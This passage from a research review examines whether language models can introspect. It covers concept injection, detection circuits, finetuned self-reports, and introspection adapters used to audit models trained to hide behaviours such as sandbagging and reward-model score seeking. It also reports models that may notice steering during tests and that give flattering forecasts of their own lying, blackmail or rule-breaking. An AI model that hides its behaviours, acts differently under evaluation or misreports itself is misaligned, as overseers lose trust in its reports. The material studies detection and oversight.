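Three further experiments distinguished detecting an injected concept from naming it. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept word, correct naming improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects something odd, then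 either guesses the concept or keeps generating text until the steering pushes it to the right word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who make up reasons for their own behaviour.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Their model could often pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, even though the injection was over and the order of the list changed between trials. They measured this with mutual information,

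$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $X$ is the injected concept and $Y$ the model's choice. It is 0 bits if the choice reveals nothing about the concept and $\log_2 9\approx3.17$ bits if the model is always right. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. The model was nearly perfect on "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injected pattern may simply persist in the network and influence the choice without the model recognising it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In fact, the prompt with the best identification was one where detection was no better than chance.

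### The circuit behind a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma3-27B, an open Google model, arrives at its answer. Lindsey was one of the researchers. They used a tool that breaks the network's activity into many small components called features, and found two kinds that matter:

- *Gate features*, in later layers, push the answer towards "no". They are most active when nobody has injected anything.
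- *Evidence carriers*, in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each sensitive to different kinds of change, and they suppress the gates.

Without an injection, the gates therefore keep the answer at "no". An injection activates enough evidence carriers to switch the gates off, and the model can then report a thought. To test this, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the gates to their normal activity, which reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate activity from injected runs into runs with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depended on largely separate components in later layers, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

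The ability came from later training, not the initial training on large amounts of text. Before this later training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse replies. The later training seems to help partly by making the model reliably answer "no" when there is no thought to detect, since a "yes" is uninformative otherwise.

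The later training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. They also trained a small fixed addition to the activations on 400 concepts, which raised detection on 100 new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They think the addition mostly makes the model more likely to report what it already registers. But it was trained on the correct answers to this question, so the result is weaker evidence of an ability that arises without such training.

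### A general push towards "yes"

Injecting a pattern might simply make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. But the effect may depend on which questions are asked. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their injections barely affected answers to plain factual questions, but shifted answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, these answers shifted more than the answers about injected thoughts.

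Lederman and Mahowald used controls much closer to the real question. They asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often as it did when asked about itself, so the apparent detection there could be a bias towards yes. Even at one of the better layers, where answers about itself and the other model differed clearly, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at that layer, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than a comparison with ordinary factual questions would suggest.

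A geometric argument also counts against a simple push towards yes. Suppose the model reports a thought whenever the injected pattern $v$ points far enough along one "yes" direction $d$, that is, when $v\cdot d>t$. The model says no when $v=0$, so $t$ can't be negative. Then $v$ and its opposite $-v$ can never both trigger a report, because at least one of $v\cdot d$ and $-v\cdot d$ is zero or less. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, $A$ and $B$, and injected both $A-B$ and $B-A$. In 23.3% of the pairs, both injections triggered a report. One direction explained a good part of the differences between concepts, but it can't explain these cases.

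Some of the disagreement arises because experiments stop the injection at different times. In the discussion of *Introspection or entropy*, a post re-examining concept injection, one participant argued for comparing changes in answers to the detection question with changes in answers to factual questions. Another objected that the post's code kept steering the model while it answered, which directly makes words about the concept more likely. The experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues meet both points, because the researchers also measured changes in answers to factual questions and switched the injection off before asking anything.

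### Detecting anything unusual

Even a model that responds to the injection may not be detecting it as an injection. Lindsey compared only normal trials with injected ones, so "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a third kind of trial to separate the two. In this "gaslight" condition, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

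When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of hits. They also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. These misclassifications are weak evidence on their own, because a model that has detected something unusual and has only those two options might reasonably choose "injection".

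The better test let the models choose "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer. Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also did well with two choices but failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' result with the false description also suggests this, since their model detected a change but apparently could not identify what kind.

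This doesn't show that the models lack introspection. Singh and colleagues note that a genuine monitor could represent a state without representing where it came from, just as a person can have a tune in her head without knowing whether she has just heard it. The circuit in Gemma also does more than react to odd text, because it responds to changes in the activations that don't come from the text. But it seems to detect unusual activity, and nothing in it clearly represents that activity as the model's own thought, which is the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require.

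### Neurofeedback and cues in the input

In neurofeedback, a person watches a signal derived from their own brain activity and learns to change it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this method to language models in 2025. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences about morally good and bad acts, measured its activations along a chosen direction, and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 by the result. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

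The flaw is that the labels also follow the meaning of the sentences. If good acts mostly get a 1, any reader can learn the rule. Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the good and bad labels before choosing the direction. The new direction was still a real property of the model's activations, but it no longer matched the moral meaning, and accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions along which the activations vary most. A simple classifier that saw only the initial numerical codes for the words did as well as the model on these directions.

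Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Models in that study read a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and then had to report how strongly they believed that the capital is Paris. They chose the correct level out of three 42 to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the codes for "France" and "Rome", and none of the misleading text, were right 50 to 57% of the time. The models in both studies may still have used their internal states, but the tasks didn't require them to.

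Aoki and colleagues designed a version in which the text provides no clues. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score, without telling it what the score measured (for example, how positive its activations were). After 50 rounds, they compared models rewarded for positive activations with models rewarded for negative ones. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 settings, but always small. In the main sentiment test, the activations became more positive over time even when the scores were random.

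Failing this test doesn't rule out access, because a model might have access to its activations and still be unable to work out from 50 numbers what the score rewards. Models do better when they know the target. Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, and their activations moved towards the pattern for "aquariums". When he told them not to think about aquariums, the movement was smaller but usually still present. Aoki and colleagues object that the instruction names the target, so ordinary processing of the word could produce the effect.

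### How well the findings hold up

The results on open models remain hard to reconcile. Lederman and Mahowald report detection in Llama 3.1 405B, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure to reproduce it in the same model. Differences in scoring could explain part of the disagreement, since Lederman and Mahowald count replies that name the wrong concept as detections. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' experiments, but in the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues it reached 79 to 94% accuracy when the prompt included any of their documents.

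In *LLM Introspection*, a review published in December, Shiller (2026) reran existing versions of the test on a wide range of models. He also examined how much training a model to deny having mental states affects its answers, and how much could be explained without introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can produce much of the appearance of introspection, which generally weakens the case for it.

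Shiller accepts that the most plausible candidates are models whose internals outsiders can't inspect, and argues that the companies with access must now show that their models differ from the open ones. This seems fair. The tests on Claude didn't include a gaslight condition, and the 20% comes from models that Anthropic has since replaced. Newer models could be much better at this, or they could have learned to give firmer denials, and we can't tell which from the Opus 4.1 results.

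### From a present state to a forecast

Even perfect detection of injected thoughts would not tell an assistant whether it would abandon a correct exam answer under pushback. Suppose that it could reliably sense how unsure it is, and call this state $u$. Its chance of giving way in situation $s$ is

$$P(\text{give way}\mid s)=\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,P(\text{give way}\mid u,s).$$

The assistant learns which $u$ applies now by sensing its present state, but it still needs the last factor, which is how often it gives way when it is that unsure and a user objects in that way. It could learn this disposition from a record or from training. If the question is hypothetical, the assistant must also predict $u$, because the user's objection may change how unsure it is.

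An accurate reading of an internal state could still improve a forecast of the model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its moral verdicts far more often when its own repeated answers had been almost evenly split, so a model that could detect a close call could better predict whether its verdict would change. An alarm that didn't identify what had triggered it would be less helpful. The assistant might use it to decide to hand a case to a human reviewer, but not to predict which way its answer would change. The prefilling experiment comes closer to self-prediction because the model seems to consult a plan for what it will say, though only one word ahead.

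Success at self-prediction also does not show that a model can detect its internal states, and Lindsey prefers to call self-prediction self-modelling rather than introspection. Success on either kind of test is therefore little evidence of success on the other.

Detection could, however, make it harder to measure the behaviour that a forecast is supposed to match. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and some researchers propose to prevent this by steering its activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn against assuming that a model won't notice the steering. If it does notice, the developers may measure how it acts when it suspects tampering, and a correct forecast of its ordinary behaviour would then look wrong.

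## Training models to report dispositions they have learned

Finetuning can give a model a lasting disposition, whereas concept injection gives it a temporary state. Because the researchers choose the disposition, they know what an accurate self-report would be. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on examples of a behaviour, never on descriptions of it, and then asked the models to describe themselves.

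Betley and colleagues' simplest case is a taste for risk. The training set has 288 questions, each with a safe option and a risky one. *Interim Research Report*, a forum post that repeats the experiment, quotes a question in which meme A will certainly get 100 likes, while meme B will get either 1,000 or none. One copy of the model learns to answer with the letter of the risky option and another with the letter of the safe one. The letter given to each option varies at random, and nothing in the data labels either option as risky. When Betley and colleagues then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" in a new conversation, each copy tended to name the preference it had learned.

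*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the original experiments on open models from Google and Alibaba. All of the model's answers matched its new tendency after it was trained on risky choices, and 82% did after it was trained on code with security holes. In the third experiment, the model played a game in which it had to get a person to say a secret word without saying it itself. When asked about that word, it answered correctly 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring". As a rough comparison, a model given the wrong intervention (the one for code when the questions were about risk, or the reverse) gave the expected answers only 10 to 22% of the time.

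Models' descriptions of themselves can change as further training changes their behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated themselves as more harmful after finetuning made them behave badly, and as less harmful again after further finetuning corrected this.

Conditional behaviour is harder for models to report. Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present, and found that the models could to some extent report having such a condition. The forum post did not reproduce this result with Gemma 3 12B, whose original version claimed to have a hidden trigger at least as often as the versions that had one. The model may be too small, or Betley and colleagues' result may have been partly luck.

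### Weights that nobody could guess

A model can describe a taste for risk in one word. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report something much more detailed. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make, so that Macbeth always chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, the researchers drew five weights $\omega_i$ at random between −100 and 100. The decision-maker picks the option $o$ with the higher score

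$$U(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that the attributes are comparable.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −70 for floor area and 40 for natural light, and two condos match on the other three attributes. The first condo, with values of 0.9 for area and 0.2 for light, scores −63 + 8 = −55. The second, with 0.3 for area and 0.5 for light, scores −21 + 20 = −1. Macbeth therefore chooses the second, smaller condo.

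Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 per decision-maker, without stating the weights behind them. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimated weights correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones, so the training had mostly worked. The researchers asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute in separate conversations, so the models could not look back at their choices when reporting.

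Random weights matter because most people's preferences are easy to guess. A model that says it values large condos and high ceilings will often be right even if it knows nothing about its own decisions. In this experiment, Macbeth was as likely to prefer small condos as large ones, so common sense could help only a little, and only if finetuning had left some of the model's ordinary preferences in place. Plunkett and colleagues checked for this by asking the original models the same questions and comparing their answers with the finetuned models' weights.

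| Correlation of reported weights with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, instilled weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Finetuned model's reports, instilled weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

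For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves, so the tests covered only weights that the models had never seen written down. The training reports deliberately gave the intended weights instead of the slightly different ones that the models had learned. The differences probably reflected common-sense preferences, and the researchers did not want to train the models to report those.

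The last two rows concern 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special weights. This improvement is harder to interpret because, without randomly assigned weights, guessing can't be ruled out. If a model chooses cereal for Jean Valjean based on what such a man would probably like, it can base its report on the same idea. Training on reports may have mainly taught it to put such ideas into numbers.

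An outsider with the 5,000 training choices could estimate the instilled weights by regression, much as Plunkett and colleagues did with the models' new choices. The models' reports of these weights would therefore probably not count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, which gives the outsider the training data. The reports are also about characters, and a model could learn that Macbeth dislikes large condos in the same way that it learns anything else about Macbeth.

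### One adapter for many models

Plunkett and colleagues trained a model to report on itself. A developer might prefer a tool that works on any finetuned version of a model, including versions whose training data nobody has inspected. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early tool of this kind, and *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended it.

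Both use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way of finetuning. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a large table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and trains a small correction,

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BC,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $C$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ is small. If $d=k=4096$ and $r=16$, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in $W$. The full set of corrections is an adapter, which a developer can attach to a model or remove.

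Goel and colleagues finetuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up its own topic after a secret code. They trained one shared adapter on 4,660 copies to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without it. A second adapter, trained to state the news headline behind a model's training stories, scored 4.22. On the other's task, each adapter scored about as low as a model with no adapter. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret codes, each of the five models they tested gave no correct answers in 100 attempts.

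Shenoy and colleagues used larger models and much more varied behaviours. Starting from a model $M$, usually Llama-3.3-70B, they made 682 finetuned copies in eight categories. One copy refers to tidal pools in any conversation, another always recommends the cheapest home, and another plays down fire risks. Each copy $M_i$ is the original model with its own adapter $\Delta_i$ attached, written $M\oplus\Delta_i$, and has a known behaviour $b_i$. The introspection adapter $A$ is a further adapter that all the copies share. For a question $x$, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and a correct description $y$ of that copy's behaviour, training minimises

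$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(M_i,x,y)}\big[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\big].$$

This loss is low when each copy gives a high probability to its own description. Only $A$ changes during training, while $M$ and every $\Delta_i$ stay fixed. Two copies can receive the same question and the same $A$ but need different answers, and they differ only in $\Delta_i$. The adapter therefore has to make the model's output depend on what finetuning changed in each copy, because memorising one good answer would not work for both.

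An adapter can also learn to invent plausible behaviours. To discourage this, Shenoy and colleagues held back 10% of the behaviours and let the adapter describe those copies. A language model scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The researchers then formed pairs of a better description $y^+$, which had to score at least 7, and a worse one $y^-$, which had to score at least 2 points lower. Some pairs set the true description against one of an unrelated behaviour. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose standard loss is

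$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_A(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_A(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability under the adapter being trained, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the adapter from the first stage, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The constant $\beta$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences between the two adapters' probabilities. The loss falls as the adapter being trained makes the accurate description more likely and the inaccurate one less likely, relative to the first stage.

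### What the adapters find

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and has been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questions a model with the help of one auditing tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the model's behaviour is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. The six-point lead over the next-best tool is useful but modest.

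Shenoy and colleagues also counted correct descriptions directly, without the investigator. The adapter produced at least one for 50 of the 56 models. This is a generous measure, because a model that gives one correct description among many wrong ones counts as a success. In their summary of the work, they warn that this count doesn't show whether an auditor would have picked out the correct descriptions.

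The adapter helps larger models more. Across three Qwen3 models trained with it, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. These figures are for new behaviours from familiar categories, and accuracy is much lower on unfamiliar models, such as those in AuditBench. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of training categories for the 14-billion-parameter model from one to seven, the share of correct descriptions rose from 20.5% to 64.4% for familiar kinds of behaviour. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

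False alarms are the main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues call the rate high but give no overall figure. A model without any of the trained behaviours tends to claim one from the adapter's training set, especially if it is the original model $M$. They do give a rate for one kind of claim. On two models that underperform on purpose, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably, 33.0% of responses claimed some such underperformance. On AuditBench models, which don't have this behaviour, 15.8% did. Suppose that one model in ten underperforms on purpose. After a single response that claims it, the probability is

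$$\frac{0.1\times0.330}{0.1\times0.330+0.9\times0.158}\approx0.19,$$

so the claim is a reason to investigate further but far from a finding. Many responses would be more informative than one, though less so than if they were independent.

DPO increased the share of correct descriptions, and Shenoy and colleagues think it did so by suppressing invented ones. But this does not directly show that DPO reduces false alarms on models with nothing to report. In another experiment, they added yes-or-no questions to the training, including whether the model had a particular behaviour, and accuracy on these exceeded 90%. That experiment may be a better starting point for studying false alarms.

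The adapter also failed to identify the goal behind a set of behaviours. One audited model had 52 habits that all served a single aim, getting high scores from a reward model (a system that rates replies during training). Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of these habits with the adapter and two without it. The 16 included one that the model had generalised to without direct training. But the model never reported that it was trying to get high scores. The adapter had learned from model copies labelled with individual behaviours, so its training did not reward explaining why several behaviours occur together.

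Most of these tests concern something that finetuning added after the adapter's starting point. To test whether adapters can also report earlier behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues trained new adapters on models that already had one of two AuditBench behaviours. The adapters' descriptions were correct 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added later. Both models had scored 0% under direct questioning, so the adapters helped, but they were much better at reporting behaviours added later than ones already present.

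### Monitoring or a stored fact

A correct report of a learned disposition has at least two possible explanations. The model may monitor its own decision process, so when asked about risk, it examines how it weighs risky options. Or the training that made it take risks may also have stored something like the sentence "I am risk-seeking", which the model recalls without examining how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues say their results fit either explanation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also cite these results in *Can LLMs Introspect?* as possible stored self-knowledge, despite the strong controls against guessing.

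The difference matters for prediction because a stored fact, unlike a monitored disposition, can become out of date when behaviour changes. The lower harmfulness ratings that models gave themselves after corrective training seem to be evidence of monitoring, but the training could have replaced the stored fact along with the behaviour.

Experiments with steering vectors give more direct evidence. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemma 3 12B on the risk questions with a LoRA adapter at a single layer. They compared what the adapter added to the activations at 40 positions, 20 in a training question and 20 in a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions almost all lay along the same line, so the adapter did little more than add one fixed vector. For the cautious model, the words closest to this vector included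 "cautious" and "lowering".

Wang, Engels and colleagues next removed the adapter and trained a single vector on the choices alone. The model made the trained choices and described itself accordingly. Bozoukov and colleagues found the same for insecure code and the word game. A single trained vector produced correct self-reports in 87% of cases for code, 66% for "ring" and 61% for "spring", close to the rates from full finetuning.

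This suggests that training pushes the model's activations towards a general concept of risk it already has. The same push would make the model choose the risky meme and say "risk" when asked what it prefers. The report would then be true because it has the same cause as the behaviour, much as in Lindsey's example of the model that researchers push towards the word "love". On this explanation, no part of the network has to monitor another, and the model doesn't need a separate stored sentence about its preference.

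*Interim Research Report* tested this further by rewriting the self-report questions without the word "you". The vector had much the same effect on the answers, and it worked at roughly the same layers for questions about the model and for ordinary choices. If the model were consulting a special source of self-knowledge, one would expect the vector to affect its answers about itself differently. A reader of the post objected that "which is better, safety or risk?" is still a question about a general tendency, and that a vector could carry a behaviour and an awareness of it in different amounts. The person who replied agreed that the evidence wasn't conclusive.

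Models can also infer facts unrelated to themselves from scattered training examples. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a model on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 12345", and it could then identify the city and answer questions about it. Adding a single vector wherever the code name appeared was enough to produce this ability too. A model that reports its own taste for risk may therefore have learned this fact from examples in the same way it learns facts about other things.

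Bozoukov and colleagues add that the vectors for risk and insecure code are nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Removing the code direction from the risk vectors left at least 92% of the self-reports intact. They conclude that these tasks don't share a single representation of self-awareness. This is limited evidence against monitoring, because if the original model already had a general monitor, finetuning would only need to change what that monitor tracks, and the vectors could differ completely while the monitor stayed the same.

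A single vector is also a less natural explanation for Plunkett and colleagues' 500 random weights, since no existing concept combines a dislike of floor area with a moderate liking for light. Stored facts, one for each character and attribute, fit that result better. They also fit Naphade and colleagues' finding that a model could name its arbitrary opening words, because the model could recall an association between a prompt and a word. The researchers also restricted the model's answers in that test to the 50 possible labels.

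*Introspective Coupling* provides the best evidence for a closer link between behaviour and report, because its models' explanations changed along with their behaviour. In its exam-question experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to say whether removing a hint would change its answer. When its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The researchers then copied activations from one question into another, one layer and position at a time. The copies that changed the answer were largely the ones that changed the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. This model was trained with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The correlation was 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations matched its old behaviour better.

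A sentence stored separately from the behaviour would not produce this pattern. But the model was given the exam question, so it could have relied on self-simulation, as Binder and colleagues proposed for their models trained on hypothetical questions. When a model reports a general disposition, it has no particular question to simulate answering.

Goel and colleagues suggest that an adapter may find a hidden topic by activating a version of the behaviour and describing what comes out. This would explain why the adapters failed to report the secret codes, because the model would have to work backwards from the behaviour to the input that causes it. If finetuning had stored a complete sentence such as "I talk about basketball when I see this code", the code should have been as easy to report as the topic. But finetuning could have stored a fact that left out the code, since the codes appeared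 only in users' messages and the copies had learned to produce only the replies.

Very small introspection adapters work well. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter at a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions without an adapter. Such a small addition can't contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so most of the information must already be in the finetuned copies in a form the network can put into words. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an existing ability, but they don't claim that it produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. A vector that makes a model more likely to describe its habits would improve its reports whether the model monitors those habits or remembers them.

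None of these methods yet gets an assistant to report how often it gives way when users push back. Pushing an assistant towards a concept can make it say that it gives way, and an adapter can make it describe the habit, but neither method necessarily distinguishes giving way in 10% of cases from giving way in 40%. Blandfort and Pawar found that finetuning the assistant on its measured rates, the obvious remedy, also changes the behaviour it is learning to report.

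## Whether a model's description of its behaviour is about that model

An assistant can predict its own behaviour correctly from general knowledge about assistants, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the assistant is describing itself in particular. Suppose it expects to abandon correct answers more often in law than in chemistry, and it does. If most assistants do the same, it may have made the forecast without knowing anything specific to itself, just as almost anyone can truthfully say "I would be nervous before a big speech".

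Blandfort and Pawar designed *Strangers to Themselves* around this problem. They compared models' forecasts about themselves with forecasts that need no self-knowledge.

### Taking the self out of the question

The generic-agent control replaces the question "in how many would you change your answer?" with one about how often "capable AI agents in general" would change theirs. If the answers about agents in general predict a model's behaviour as well as its answers about itself do, then asking about the model itself has not made the forecast more accurate.

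The cross-model average requires no question at all. If $m_{ik}$ is the measured rate of model $k$ in condition $i$ (an exam subject, for example), the prediction for model $j$ is the average over the $n$ other models,

$$\bar m_i^{(-j)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\neq j}m_{ik}.$$

This average shows how much of the behaviour models have in common. Self-prediction doesn't have to beat it, because researchers must measure many models before they can calculate the average.

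The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that even a perfect forecaster could expect. If a model's true rate of giving way in law is 30% and researchers test it on 16 answers, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in measured rates that reflects real differences between conditions. The ceiling is then

$$c=\sqrt{\rho}.$$

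Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where $\rho$ was below 0.5, which puts the ceiling below about 0.71.

These quantities also give an estimate of how much there is for a model to know about itself. If the cross-model average correlates with a model's behaviour at $r_{\text{pool}}$, the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

With $r_{\text{pool}}=0.6$ and $c=0.9$, for example, the share is 56%. The estimates ranged from about 4% for exam accuracy to about 97% for an evaluation of rule-breaking by agents. The exam estimate is low because models find the same subjects hard. Poor self-prediction on exams is therefore weak evidence about a model's self-knowledge, since there is almost nothing specific to that model to predict.

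### Nine evaluations and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations. Besides pushback and exam accuracy, these covered discrimination in decisions such as loans, the use of forbidden tools under pressure, wrong answers that earn extra points, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two used a simulated airline service desk to measure how often the agent broke the airline's policy and how often it passed the customer to a human. They tested six small or mid-sized models, as well as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran these last three with reasoning on and off, which made twelve model entries in total. They chose their prompts on one part of the data, wrote down their main claims, and then scored everything once on the rest.

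| Information available | Source of the forecast | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured history | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured history | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
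| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Cross-model average | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking about the model itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. Even with the exact items, the median self-forecast reached only 27% of its noise ceiling.

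The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers is slightly inflated because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels random errors. The average could predict a model's behaviour better than the model's own answers do, even if those answers were slightly more accurate than any other single model's. In a fairer test, which took one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

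The generic-agent control has a weakness too. A model asked about agents in general might imagine itself and report the result, so the two questions would give the same result even if the model had self-knowledge. The development data showed signs of this. When models predicted a named model's exam scores, their answers fitted their own scores better (0.28) than the named model's (0.21). In the final test, however, models' forecasts didn't fit their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, as they should have if the general answers drew on much self-knowledge.

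A further check looks only at what changes when the question is about "you". Let $p_i^{\text{self}}$ and $p_i^{\text{gen}}$ be a model's forecasts about itself and about agents in general. If the model knows how it differs from others, then

$$p_i^{\text{self}}-p_i^{\text{gen}}\quad\text{should rise and fall with}\quad m_{ij}-\bar m_i^{(-j)}.$$

The correlation was between −0.03 and 0.05 in four versions of this test. However, forecasts made with the exact items added a little to what the cross-model average predicted, mainly for discrimination and pushback. This could come from limited self-knowledge or from reading the items well.

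### A flattering shift

Models gave more favourable forecasts when asked about "you" than when asked about agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were given a description, and 9 points lower when they were given the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their forecasts from a description were 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less certain than the claims they had written down in advance.

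A less flattering forecast isn't always more accurate. On wrong answers for extra points, models' forecasts for themselves were 2 points too low on average, while their general forecasts were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, the general question reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but the average size of the error was similar, at 27 points compared with 25 for self-reports. Developers could use the general question to reduce systematic optimism, but they can't rely on it to be accurate in individual cases.

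Describing a harmful behaviour more explicitly often led to stronger denials. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for taking extra points fell from 75% to 0% when the prompt spelled out that this meant choosing a wrong answer.

The models might have accurate information about their behaviour but withhold it. To test this on the smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, and the researchers compare the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item. The resulting forecasts had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Prompts that used slang and reassured the model that all models do it produced a correlation of 0.47 for one model on one evaluation, but this approach didn't work on the others. The results fit ignorance better than concealment, though the researchers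 say they can't fully separate the two.

### Scale, histories and training

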